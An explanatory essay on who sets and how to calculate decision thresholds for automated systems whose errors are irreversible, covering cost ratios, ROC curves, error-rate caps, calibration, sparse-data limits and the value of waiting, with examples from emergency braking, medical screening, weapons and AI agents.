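# Who sets the decision threshold when an AI system's action is irreversible

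## What a decision threshold is and why irreversible errors matter

A decision threshold is the cut-off that determines whether an automated system acts. A model first computes a score from the data about a case, and the score is higher when the case looks more like one that calls for action. A rule then makes the system act if the score is at or above the threshold. Spam filters work this way, as do defibrillators that analyse a heart rhythm before delivering a shock, cars that brake on their own, and some weapons.

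The data are usually ambiguous, so the system will sometimes act when it should not and sometimes fail to act when it should. The threshold determines how often each error occurs. In a spam filter, the threshold matters little. In a car or a weapon, one of the errors may kill someone, and nobody can correct that afterwards, so it matters where the threshold came from and who chose it.

### A car that brakes on its own

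Suppose a car's automatic emergency braking software reduces its camera and radar data to a single score for how likely a collision is. (Real systems track several quantities, but the logic is the same.) Engineers pick a threshold, and the car brakes when the score reaches it. The car is right if it brakes for a child in the road or drives on past a shadow. If it brakes hard for the shadow, that is a wrongful action, which statisticians call a false positive ("positive" here means that the case calls for action). If it drives on into the child, that is a missed action, or false negative.

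Wrongful braking does happen. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, which doesn't establish how often the cars braked unnecessarily.

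Two rates describe how a system performs at a given threshold. Write s for the score and t for the threshold:

- true positive rate, also called sensitivity = P(s ≥ t, given that the case calls for action)
- false positive rate = P(s ≥ t, given that the case does not call for action)

For the car, the true positive rate is the share of real emergencies in which it brakes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes in which it brakes anyway. The share of emergencies it misses is one minus the true positive rate. Each threshold t gives one pair of rates, called its operating point. Raising t lowers both rates because the car brakes only when s ≥ t.

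### Moving the threshold and improving the model

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a hypothetical mammography clinic that calls a woman back for more tests when her estimated probability of cancer is above 5%. At that threshold, the true positive rate might be 0.80 and the false positive rate 0.20. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 2%, using the same images and model, the rates might become 0.95 and 0.50. The clinic would then find 15 more of every 100 women with cancer, but it would also tell 30 more of every 100 women without cancer that they may have it.

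A model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the system never acts, to the upper right, where the system always acts. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve. The curve is a straight diagonal for a model no better than chance and bows further towards the upper left as the model improves.

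Only a better model can reduce both errors. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read a set of mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. Unaided, they found 67 of every 100 cancers at a false positive rate of 0.20. With the aid, they could find 80 at the same false positive rate, find 67 at a false positive rate of 0.08, or choose a threshold between those two. So someone still has to choose a threshold even when the model improves.

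Carmakers and NHTSA have argued over this distinction. The agency's braking rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires cars to avoid all contact with the obstacle in its track tests. Manufacturers and suppliers objected that cars would then have to brake earlier and from further away, and would brake for nothing more often. Honda gave the example of a vehicle parked on the right where the road bends left, which is briefly straight ahead but poses no danger. NHTSA replied that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not brake there. The manufacturers were describing a move along one curve and the agency a move to a higher one, and both can be correct. To support its position, NHTSA reported that at least one of the six model year 2023 cars it tested with pedestrian dummies met all the performance requirements. That result shows that the no-contact standard is achievable, but a track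 test in ideal conditions cannot show how often the same car brakes for nothing on ordinary roads.

How often it does so depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that call for action. Suppose a car meets 10,000 doubtful scenes in a year, and one of them is a real emergency. At a false positive rate of 1%, the car brakes unnecessarily about 100 times and correctly at most once. The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for HIV screening among a company's employees, of whom about 3 in 1,000 carried the virus. Even after a positive screening test and a positive confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 0.13.

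A threshold that suits one population may therefore suit another badly. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which the best threshold for a screening test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 17% when one person in ten has the disease. When one in a hundred has it, the best threshold for the same test has a sensitivity of 42% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 1,000 people at the lower prevalence, the old threshold would detect 8 of the 10 who are ill and produce about 168 false alarms, while the new one would detect about 4 and produce about 10. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, which the formula in the next section takes into account.

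### Degrees of irreversibility

Actions can be reversible to different degrees. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents (programs in which a language model operates other software) into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Deleting a file is restorable only if a backup holds the full earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. Without a backup, the same command may be irreversible, so the class depends on the circumstances as much as on the command.

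Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on how hard it is to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which offers another classification of agents' actions, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. By that definition, the loss of a file may be irreversible even if a team could rebuild it with a year of work. A death is the extreme case, because money may go to the family but nothing can compensate the person who died.

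Severity is separate from reversibility, as Waghmare and Sufi insist. An action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. Conversely, an irreversible action may be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and most such emails do no harm. Thresholds are hard to set when an error would be both severe and irreversible.

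### When acting is lethal and when not acting is

The irreversible error may be acting when the system should hold back, or holding back when it should act. A weapon that fires at the wrong person kills somebody. A prediction that a patient will never wake may lead doctors to withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered. In both cases the lethal error is to act, and holding back often keeps the choice open. Doctors who continue treatment can still withdraw it a week later.

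For an emergency brake, the fatal error is usually a failure to act. The car can release the brake a moment after applying it, but it cannot undo a collision. Similarly, a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood, will die if a defibrillator withholds a shock and no one else intervenes.

People easily confuse these situations because the word "irreversible" fits both. Other things equal, fear of a fatal error is a reason to set a high threshold for the weapon and a low one for the brake. A general maxim such as "be cautious where the outcome is irreversible" therefore does not settle whether to raise or lower the threshold.

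For some systems, both kinds of error can be lethal. Swets and colleagues include whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship in their list of yes-or-no questions. The crew may shoot down an airliner if they fire wrongly, or die if they wrongly hold fire. Automatic emergency braking carries a similar risk in fast, close traffic, because a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), limits both errors. In specified tests, a car must stop short of a stationary vehicle and of a pedestrian dummy. In a false-activation test with a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

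Choosing a threshold is also hard when one error is much worse than the other. If a technician overlooks a crack in an aircraft wing, many passengers may die, while a false alarm wastes the airline's money and time. That difference seems to favor reporting every faint sign of a crack, but cracks are so rare that, as Swets and colleagues point out, even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce more false alarms than anyone can handle.

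### Thresholds that nobody wrote down

An explicit threshold is one that somebody chose and recorded as a judgement about errors. An implicit threshold affects errors in the same way, but it comes from a default, timer, filter or limit that nobody recorded as such a judgement.

Software defaults are the simplest form. In scikit-learn, a widely used free machine-learning library, the standard function for predicting a class returns "yes" when the estimated probability is above 0.5. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns that this cut-off is a poor choice for most uses. In its example, which scores decisions by an insurance company's costs and gains, the best threshold is around 0.02. A programmer who keeps the default accepts a cut-off 25 times as high, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

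A delay can have the same effect as a high decision threshold. If software must wait a second after detecting a hazard before it may brake, as in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, it cannot respond in time to a hazard that leaves less than a second, however high the hazard's score. A cap on force has a similar effect, because a system that may brake only gently cannot prevent a collision that requires hard braking. Filters on nuisance alarms can also block necessary actions. To stop false braking for parked cars, engineers might have the software ignore stationary objects on bends, but it would then also ignore a broken-down car in the lane. Engineers may record any of these settings as a matter of comfort or smooth running, but each still raises the rate of missed actions.

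A broad matching rule, like a low threshold, catches things it shouldn't. If someone tells an agent to delete every file with "test" in its name, the agent will also delete "latest_accounts", because "latest" contains "test". The instruction doesn't use a score, but the breadth of the pattern determines how many of the wrong files the agent deletes.

### Who may end up setting it

The engineer often sets the threshold. The textbook chapter *CAD optimal operating point*, on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images, describes this as a familiar problem for the algorithm's designer, who must decide how high a mark has to score before the radiologist sees it.

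Sometimes a manufacturer sets one threshold for all its customers. The makers of early HIV tests chose the cut-offs, and Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for the values. One test detected 95% of infections with a false positive rate of 17%, and another detected 92% with a rate of 5%. The makers had chosen these cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood, and did not change them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people.

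Buyers can set their own decision thresholds if the product lets them. For example, American law schools use a common kind of admissions index, a score that predicts first-year grades. Each school chooses the scores above which it admits applicants by default and below which it rejects them by default.

In other settings, the system's operator sets the threshold, whether that is a technician, a doctor or a military commander. In the 1970s, technicians at 17 US Air Force bases carried out more than 250 inspections of the same 149 metal specimens, and their false positive rates ranged from zero to almost one. Swets and colleagues took this as a sign that nobody controlled the thresholds. Users of AI agents also adjust how freely the software may act. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action. New users switch to full automatic approval in about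 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions do so in more than 40%.

Professional bodies can set a threshold for a whole profession, for instance through guidance on how certain a prognosis must be before doctors withdraw treatment. Regulators can set rules that bind everyone, though these may cover only part of the decision. NHTSA prescribes what a car must do in automatic braking tests but, as it explained in the Federal Register, leaves the level of accuracy and reliability to manufacturers. Drivers have little say, since only police vehicles may have a switch meant for turning the system off, apart from exceptions such as towing. Under the standard's text, most new cars must comply from September 2029, but NHTSA has moved to delay that by two years, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

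The people who bear the errors can sometimes set the threshold themselves. Some men with prostate cancer do this when doctors show them charts with the probability that the cancer has spread and let them weigh the treatments. A pedestrian cannot set the threshold at which an approaching car brakes automatically. The closest equivalent was the public consultation on NHTSA's draft braking rule, in which cities and road-safety groups commented alongside the manufacturers.

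## Calculating a threshold from the costs of each error

Anyone who can quantify the harm from each kind of error can calculate the threshold that does the least harm on average. The calculation combines a value judgement about how many times worse one error is than the other with a factual estimate of the probability that a case calls for action.

### The cost rule

Let W be the cost of a wrongful action and M the cost of a missed one, in any common unit, such as dollars or years of life. (Whose costs belong in W and M is an ethical question for a later section.) Let p be the probability that the case at hand calls for action. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost of holding back is pM. Acting is at least as good as holding back when

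(1 − p)W ≤ pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W ≤ p(W + M), so the system should act when

p ≥ W/(W + M)

If firing at the wrong person is nine times as bad as failing to fire at the right one, a weapon should fire only at a probability of 0.9 or more. If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake at a probability of 0.01 or more. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the severity of both errors leaves the threshold unchanged. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best decision may therefore be to act as if the less probable case were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

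Correct decisions can also cause harm, so W and M are differences. W is how much worse acting is than holding back when the case does not call for action, and M is how much worse holding back is than acting when it does. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, use the example of prostate cancer, where treatment can cause impotence whether or not the patient needed it. If C is the harm of impotence and L is the harm of death from the untreated disease, then W = C and M = L − C, so the threshold is C/L. A doctor who uses a threshold of 0.5 is therefore assuming that death is twice as bad as impotence.

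People also make mistakes by measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used German dataset of loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The profit from a repaid loan should instead be entered under lending, as a gain of 1. In this case both versions give W = 1 and M = 5, so the threshold is the same, and the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is at least 1/6. But an analyst who entered the profit in both places would double W and raise the threshold to 2/7.

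The costs may also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The rule gives a threshold of about 23% for a $50 payment and about 4% for a $1,000 payment, so a single threshold would be too strict for some payments and too lax for others. Similarly, a car's braking threshold should depend on its speed and on how closely another car is following.

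### Reading a cost ratio from a threshold

The rule also works backwards. If t = W/(W + M), then

W/M = t/(1 − t)

A threshold t has an implied cost ratio of t/(1 − t), which is the number of missed actions that together would have to be as bad as one wrongful action for t to be the best threshold. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, 0.9 implies a ratio of 9 to 1, and 0.99 implies 99 to 1. Below 0.5, a missed action counts as worse than a wrongful one. A mammography clinic that calls women back at a 5% probability of cancer is treating one missed cancer as equal to 19 needless callbacks. At a 2% threshold, the figure would be 49.

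Near the ends of the scale, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the implied ratio. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ratio from 1 to 1.5, while moving from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it from 99 to 999. Two engineers who both describe their threshold as "about 99%" may differ severalfold in the weight they give a wrongful death.

The cost ratio implied by a threshold may not match anyone's beliefs. The person who set the threshold may have been thinking about staff workload, or may not have been thinking about errors at all. Standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy. Elkan notes that this amounts to a threshold of 0.5, and so to equal costs for both errors. Researchers who choose between models by accuracy make the same assumption. If they choose a model to advise judges on custody this way, they treat a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. Flores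 and colleagues used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and tally how the papers evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy accounted for more than half of the tally at two of the conferences, one of them devoted to fairness and accountability.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

Many scores are not probabilities, so nobody can compare them with W/(W + M) directly. The ROC curve offers another route to the same answer. Write π for the prevalence, F for the false positive rate and T for the true positive rate. The average cost per case is

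(1 − π) × F × W + π × (1 − T) × M

Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold slightly, so that F rises by ΔF and T by ΔT. The additional wrongful actions cost (1 − π) × W × ΔF, and the additional correct actions save π × M × ΔT. The change is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger, which means as long as

ΔT/ΔF > ((1 − π)/π) × (W/M)

The left side of the equation is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at the lower left, where the threshold is strict, and flattens as the threshold falls. The best operating point is where the slope equals the right side of the equation.

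The factor (1 − π)/π is the number of harmless cases for each case that calls for action, and W/M is the harm of a wrongful action divided by the harm of a missed one. The first factor makes the best threshold stricter when emergencies are rare. In the screening example from the National Academies, early detection adds half a year of life and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year, so W/M is 0.1. At a prevalence of 10%, the best slope is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, near the middle of most curves. At 1%, it is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, close to the corner where the test is almost never positive.

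Prevalence does not appear in the rule p ≥ W/(W + M) because a correct probability already reflects it. If emergencies become rarer, the same camera image should produce a lower p. The threshold on p stays the same, so the threshold on the raw score has to rise.

### A worked example

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and should act in 200 of them. Its engineers can choose among three operating points. The lenient one has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the middle one 70% and 0.5%, and the strict one 40% and 0.05%. They can also leave the system switched off.

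At the lenient point, the system acts wrongly in 490 of 9,800 cases (5%) and misses 20 of 200 (10%). The table gives these two counts for the other options, with total costs in units of one missed action. At a cost ratio of 9, for example, the strict point has 4.9 wrong actions and 120 missed ones, so its total cost is 4.9 × 9 + 120 = 164.1.

| Option | Wrongful actions | Missed actions | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 9 | Cost at ratio 20 |
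|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 490 | 20 | 510 | 4,430 | 9,820 |
| Middle | 49 | 60 | **109** | 501 | 1,040 |
| Strict | 4.9 | 120 | 124.9 | **164.1** | 218 |
| Never act | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** |

If the two errors are equally bad, the middle point is best. If a wrongful action is nine times as bad as the other error, the strict point is best. If it is 20 times as bad, it is better not to use the system at all.

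The best choice changes where two options have the same total cost. If r is the cost ratio, the middle and strict points have equal totals when 60 + 49r = 120 + 4.9r, so r = 60/44.1, or about 1.4. The strict point and never acting have equal totals when 120 + 4.9r = 200, so r = 80/4.9, or about 16. The slope of the ROC curve gives the same values. For example, the slope between the strict point and never acting is 0.4/0.0005 = 800, and dividing by the 49 harmless cases for every genuine one gives about 16.

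At a cost ratio of 20, the strict system does more harm than good even though 94% of its actions are right (80 for every 4.9 that are wrong). At that ratio, at least 20/21 of its actions, or just over 95%, must be right to avoid doing net harm.

For an emergency brake, a missed action is worse than a wrongful one, so r is below 1. The lenient point becomes the best of the three when r is below 40/441, meaning a missed action is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful one. If it were more than about 466 times as bad, acting in all 10,000 cases would be better still. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) defines a classifier's operating range as the conditions under which it beats both always acting and never acting. For this system, at this prevalence, the range runs from a cost ratio of about 1/466 to about 16.

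The example includes only three thresholds, and one stricter than all of them might be better than never acting, even at a ratio of 20. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting for more evidence, which the next section covers. Finally, a missed action does less harm if a person is standing by to handle the case, which raises W/M and strengthens the argument for leaving the system off.

### Capping one error rate

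Many people find it impossible, or offensive, to put a number on W/M when one of the errors is a death. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) observes that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify precisely, and that clinicians instead require a minimum accuracy for one group of patients and then do as well as possible for the other. *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve* (Hwang, Hung and colleagues, 2018) reports that medical researchers rarely use the cost formula because the costs are hard to obtain.

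The idea of capping one error rate comes from statistical testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to learn whether any particular hypothesis was true. Such a rule might reject a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times and, within that limit, reject false ones as often as possible. Setting a threshold this way means choosing a maximum false positive rate, then picking the threshold that misses the fewest genuine cases without exceeding that rate. If failing to act is the worse error, the cap applies to the rate of missed cases instead.

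A regulator can write a cap on one type of error into a rule, and a tester can check it using only harmless cases, without knowing how common harmful ones are. A cap also gives the people exposed to that error a definite limit on their risk, which a sum of costs does not.

But choosing the cap involves the same judgement as choosing a cost ratio. To see this, divide the average cost per case by πM. What remains is

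(1 − T) + ((1 − π)/π) × (W/M) × F

This is the rate of missed actions plus a penalty on the false positive rate, whose size is the ROC slope from the cost rule. Minimising missed actions under a cap on F gives an expression of the same form, with a penalty just large enough to keep F within the cap. Tian and Feng (2021) use this correspondence in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* to solve capped problems, including ones with more than two classes, by searching for the costs that reproduce the caps.

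In the worked example, a cap of 0.1% on the false positive rate rules out the lenient and middle points. Of the remaining options, the strict point misses the fewest cases. Someone who considers a wrongful action between 1.4 and 16 times as bad as a missed case would make the same choice. A cap of 1% leads to the middle point, which implies a ratio between 0.09 and 1.4. A cap of 0.01% leaves only the option of never acting, which implies a ratio above 16.

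The implied cost ratio also changes with prevalence. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 cases call for action instead of 200. The 0.1% cap still selects the strict point, but the system now acts correctly 8 times and wrongly 5 times. The cost ratios that would justify the strict point have fallen to between 0.13 and 1.6, so the same cap now suits people who think a wrongful action is less bad than a missed one, or only a little worse.

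Neyman and Pearson wrote that deciding how to balance the two errors "must be left to the investigator". They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court should need to convict, and wrote that the answer depends on the consequences: "is the punishment death or fine". In practice people often choose a cap on one error by looking at how it affects the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, analysed 6,365 records from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings, 60 of which preceded one. They suggested that missing up to 20% of future killings might be a reasonable cap if political scientists wanted false alarms in no more than 40% of the other cases.

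Some formulas imply a value judgement without stating it. The Youden index, which Hwang and colleagues list among the common methods, selects the threshold with the largest T − F. The ROC slope is 1 there, so the implied cost ratio is π/(1 − π). At the worked example's prevalence of 2%, this treats a missed action as 49 times as bad as a wrongful one. The index selects the lenient point, with its 490 wrongful actions. For anyone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, that choice gives a total loss of 510 instead of 109.

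### When people dispute the ratio

People who disagree about the cost ratio, r, may still agree on the threshold. In the worked example, each option's total cost is a straight line in r: 20 + 490r for the lenient point, 60 + 49r for the middle, 120 + 4.9r for the strict, and a flat 200 for never acting. The best option at any value of r is the one with the lowest line. If one committee member thinks the ratio is 2 and another thinks it is 15, both should vote for the strict point. If one thinks it is 10 and another thinks it is 30, the first should vote for the strict point and the second for never acting, which costs 31 more than the strict point at a ratio of 10 and 67 less at 30.

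Drummond and Holte developed this kind of plot, which they called cost curves, to compare models. The horizontal axis covers prevalence as well as costs, so the same chart can show what happens when a system moves to a place where emergencies are rarer. On a set of Japanese credit applications, a one-question rule made fewer errors than a full decision tree when more than 44.5% of cases were positive, and more errors when fewer were. A single figure such as accuracy would not have shown that the better model depended on the share of positive cases.

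Doctors more often use decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin proposed. It plots the net benefit of a model against the threshold probability t:

net benefit = (correct actions − wrongful actions × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases

The term t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio implied by the threshold, so net benefit is the number of correct actions minus the number of wrongful ones multiplied by that ratio. Never acting always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 0.9, the strict point in the worked example has a net benefit equal to 36 correct actions per 10,000 cases, while the middle point's is minus 301. *Decision curve analysis revisited* confirms that net benefit peaks where the ROC slope is ((1 − π)/π) × (t/(1 − t)), the same slope that the cost rule gives. Readers need only the part of the chart that matches their own values.

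Another approach is to average over the disputed cost ratios. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, is proportional to the model's average cost when every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally. Flores and colleagues recommend it over accuracy for that reason. Other researchers, including Assel and colleagues, had objected that this average includes thresholds nobody would use. The objection is serious for lethal decisions because only 5% of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.95, where the cost ratio exceeds 19. A model could therefore have an excellent Brier score and still perform badly at the thresholds that matter for a weapon. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the range that people dispute, which meets the objection, but someone must choose that range.

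Averaging people's values is less suitable when those values differ because their lives differ. Two men with the same probability of prostate cancer may weigh impotence against earlier death differently without either being mistaken. A system can avoid a compromise if it can apply a separate threshold to each person, which a car approaching several pedestrians cannot do.

### Scores that are not true probabilities

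The rule p ≥ W/(W + M) works only if p is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 call for action. Suppose a commander wants a cost ratio of 99 and sets the threshold at 0.99, but only 90% of the cases that score 0.99 call for action. The system is then acting on odds of 9 to 1 in those cases. It would kill people on evidence that the commander meant to reject, even though the recorded threshold would satisfy an auditor.

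A classifier can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and once very common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they put cases in the right order. Elkan therefore advises finding the threshold by testing instead of trusting the scores as probabilities. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) averaged one naive Bayes model's loss over all cost proportions. The loss was 0.51 with the threshold fixed at 0.5, 0.33 when they treated the scores as probabilities and adjusted the threshold to the costs, and 0.19 with a method that used only the ranking of the cases. A decision tree had a lower loss than the naive Bayes model under the first two methods and a higher loss under the third.

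A change in prevalence also spoils calibration. Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative cases because real positives are scarce. Drummond and Holte mention a DNA dataset with a 1 to 1 ratio, when the ratio in actual DNA is closer to 1 to 20. Elkan gives a correction that is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). It multiplies the model's odds by the real-world prevalence odds and divides them by the prevalence odds in the training sample. If a model trained on a balanced sample gives a case a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9. In the worked example, where the real-world odds are 1 to 49, the corrected odds are 9/49 and the probability is about 16%. The correction assumes that positive cases look the same in both settings and that negative cases do too, so it cannot help if the emergencies themselves have changed.

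Recent AI products can also produce poorly calibrated scores. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text, along with several simpler baselines. The tasks included blocking harmful messages and discarding irrelevant documents. For each task, they set a risk budget, the largest acceptable share of errors among the items that the system let through or threw away. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, a developer could meet a 5% budget by letting through only messages with a score below 0.05. This method exceeded the budget in 105 of 250 settings, once by 73 percentage points. One commercial model's probabilities were off by an average of 3 percentage points on one dataset and 29 on another, so a vendor's general assurance that its scores are calibrated is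 weak evidence that they will be calibrated for a new use.

### Too little data in the extreme tail

Testing a threshold on real cases avoids relying on the scores, but a sample can also mislead. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and chose the lowest threshold in each that kept the sample's false positive rate to 5% or less. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, because the method aims exactly at the limit and leaves no margin for sampling error. Huang found that the results are worse when the same data are also used to set the model's weights, because fitting favours whichever combination happened to do well in that sample. Classifiers fitted to detect 95% of cases detected less than 95% of new cases on average.

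The remedy is to leave a margin. Tong and colleagues take harmless cases not used in training, rank them by score, and choose a threshold high enough that the true rate has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding the cap. Messoudi and Mansar compared a similar method with thresholds that only met the cap in the sample. On new data, the thresholds without a margin exceeded the cap in 108 of 209 settings, though usually by little, while those with a margin exceeded it in 12 of 153. However, the cautious method often produced no acceptable threshold, and with a cap of 5% it produced one in only 10 of 47 settings.

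More data would have helped, and the amount needed grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. If the true error rate is q, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that probability is 5%. For small q, this works out at

q ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule, which they credit to Hanley, when colleagues reported new keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a death rate above about 3%.

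A developer needs about 3,000 harmless cases without an error to show that a wrongful action rate is below 0.1%, and about 6,000 to show that it is below 0.05%, the rate at the strict point. One error raises the requirement for the 0.1% claim from 3,000 to about 4,700. For missed actions, only genuine emergencies count. If 2% of cases are emergencies, a developer would need about 150,000 cases to find 3,000 of them. The cases must also be independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. Video frames from one afternoon's drive, for example, are so closely related that 3,000 of them count as far fewer than 3,000 cases.

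The shortage of data affects this calculation as well as the safety claim. Suppose the strict point's rate of 0.05% came from a test with 5 wrongful actions in 10,000 harmless cases. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.016% to 0.12%, so the ratio above which never acting is better, calculated earlier as 16, could be anywhere from about 7 to 50. People who agreed that a wrongful action was 20 times as bad as a missed one would still not know whether to switch the system on.

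Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that putting the upper limit itself into the cost formula can backfire, and recommend using all the available information and the whole range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. Suppose one system has had no errors in 300 trials and another none in 3,000. Their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%, so the first looks ten times as dangerous, although they differ only in how long people have tested them. And if engineers inflate the estimated rate of wrongful action without doing the same for missed actions, they will set the threshold too high and more people will die for lack of action. The 3/n limit is the right figure for checking whether a developer has demonstrated a claimed error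 rate, but the cost formula needs a best estimate of each rate and a check on whether the decision would change if the estimate were wrong.

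## How irreversibility changes the calculation

The cost rule compares acting now with never acting, but the real choice is often between acting now and waiting. A commander who holds fire can usually still fire ten minutes later, but nobody can take back a shot. Waiting therefore has an advantage that the rule leaves out, because the commander may learn something in those ten minutes.

### What waiting is worth

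Economists first worked out this advantage for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what economists now call option value or quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with an owner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns at the start of the second period how valuable each use will be. The owner can use that information to choose between them only if the land is still undeveloped.

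Let B₀ be the second-period benefit of preserved land and B₁ that of developed land, both unknown at first, and let E stand for the average over the possible outcomes. Then

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The first term is the average benefit of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the benefit of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, and it exists even for someone who doesn't particularly dislike risk.

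The same reasoning applies to a weapon. Suppose a commander thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, so W = 9, M = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. A vehicle has a 0.92 probability of being a genuine target, so the threshold favours firing, with an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. But a drone will identify the vehicle with certainty in ten minutes, and the loss from striking a genuine target ten minutes late is only 0.05. Waiting is far better, because the commander will never fire wrongly and the expected loss from the delay is 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046.

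To find the new threshold, let D be the harm of acting late in a case that calls for action. If the truth is certain to emerge, waiting costs pD on average, so acting now is at least as good when (1 − p)W ≤ pD, or

p ≥ W/(W + D)

This is the cost rule with the harm of delay instead of the harm of never acting. The commander's threshold rises from 0.9 to 9/9.05, or about 0.994.

Less reliable information raises the threshold by less. If the drone is right only 90% of the time, and the commander will fire only if it confirms the target, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 if the vehicle is harmless and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 if it is genuine. Firing now is then better only if the probability that the vehicle is genuine exceeds 0.982. If the drone does no better than chance, the threshold returns to 0.9. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for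 governments, similarly notes that delay gains nothing when time will not resolve ignorance.

This does not give a standard premium for irreversibility, because the premium depends on what the decision-maker can learn and how soon. The OECD handbook describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Engineers who add a premium for waiting may still have made a larger error in W or M.

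### When delay also kills

The premium shrinks as delay becomes more harmful. If striking late is half as bad as not striking at all, the commander's threshold is 9/9.5, or 0.947. If the vehicle is about to fire on a crowded street, striking late may be as bad as never striking, in which case D equals M and the threshold is 0.9 again.

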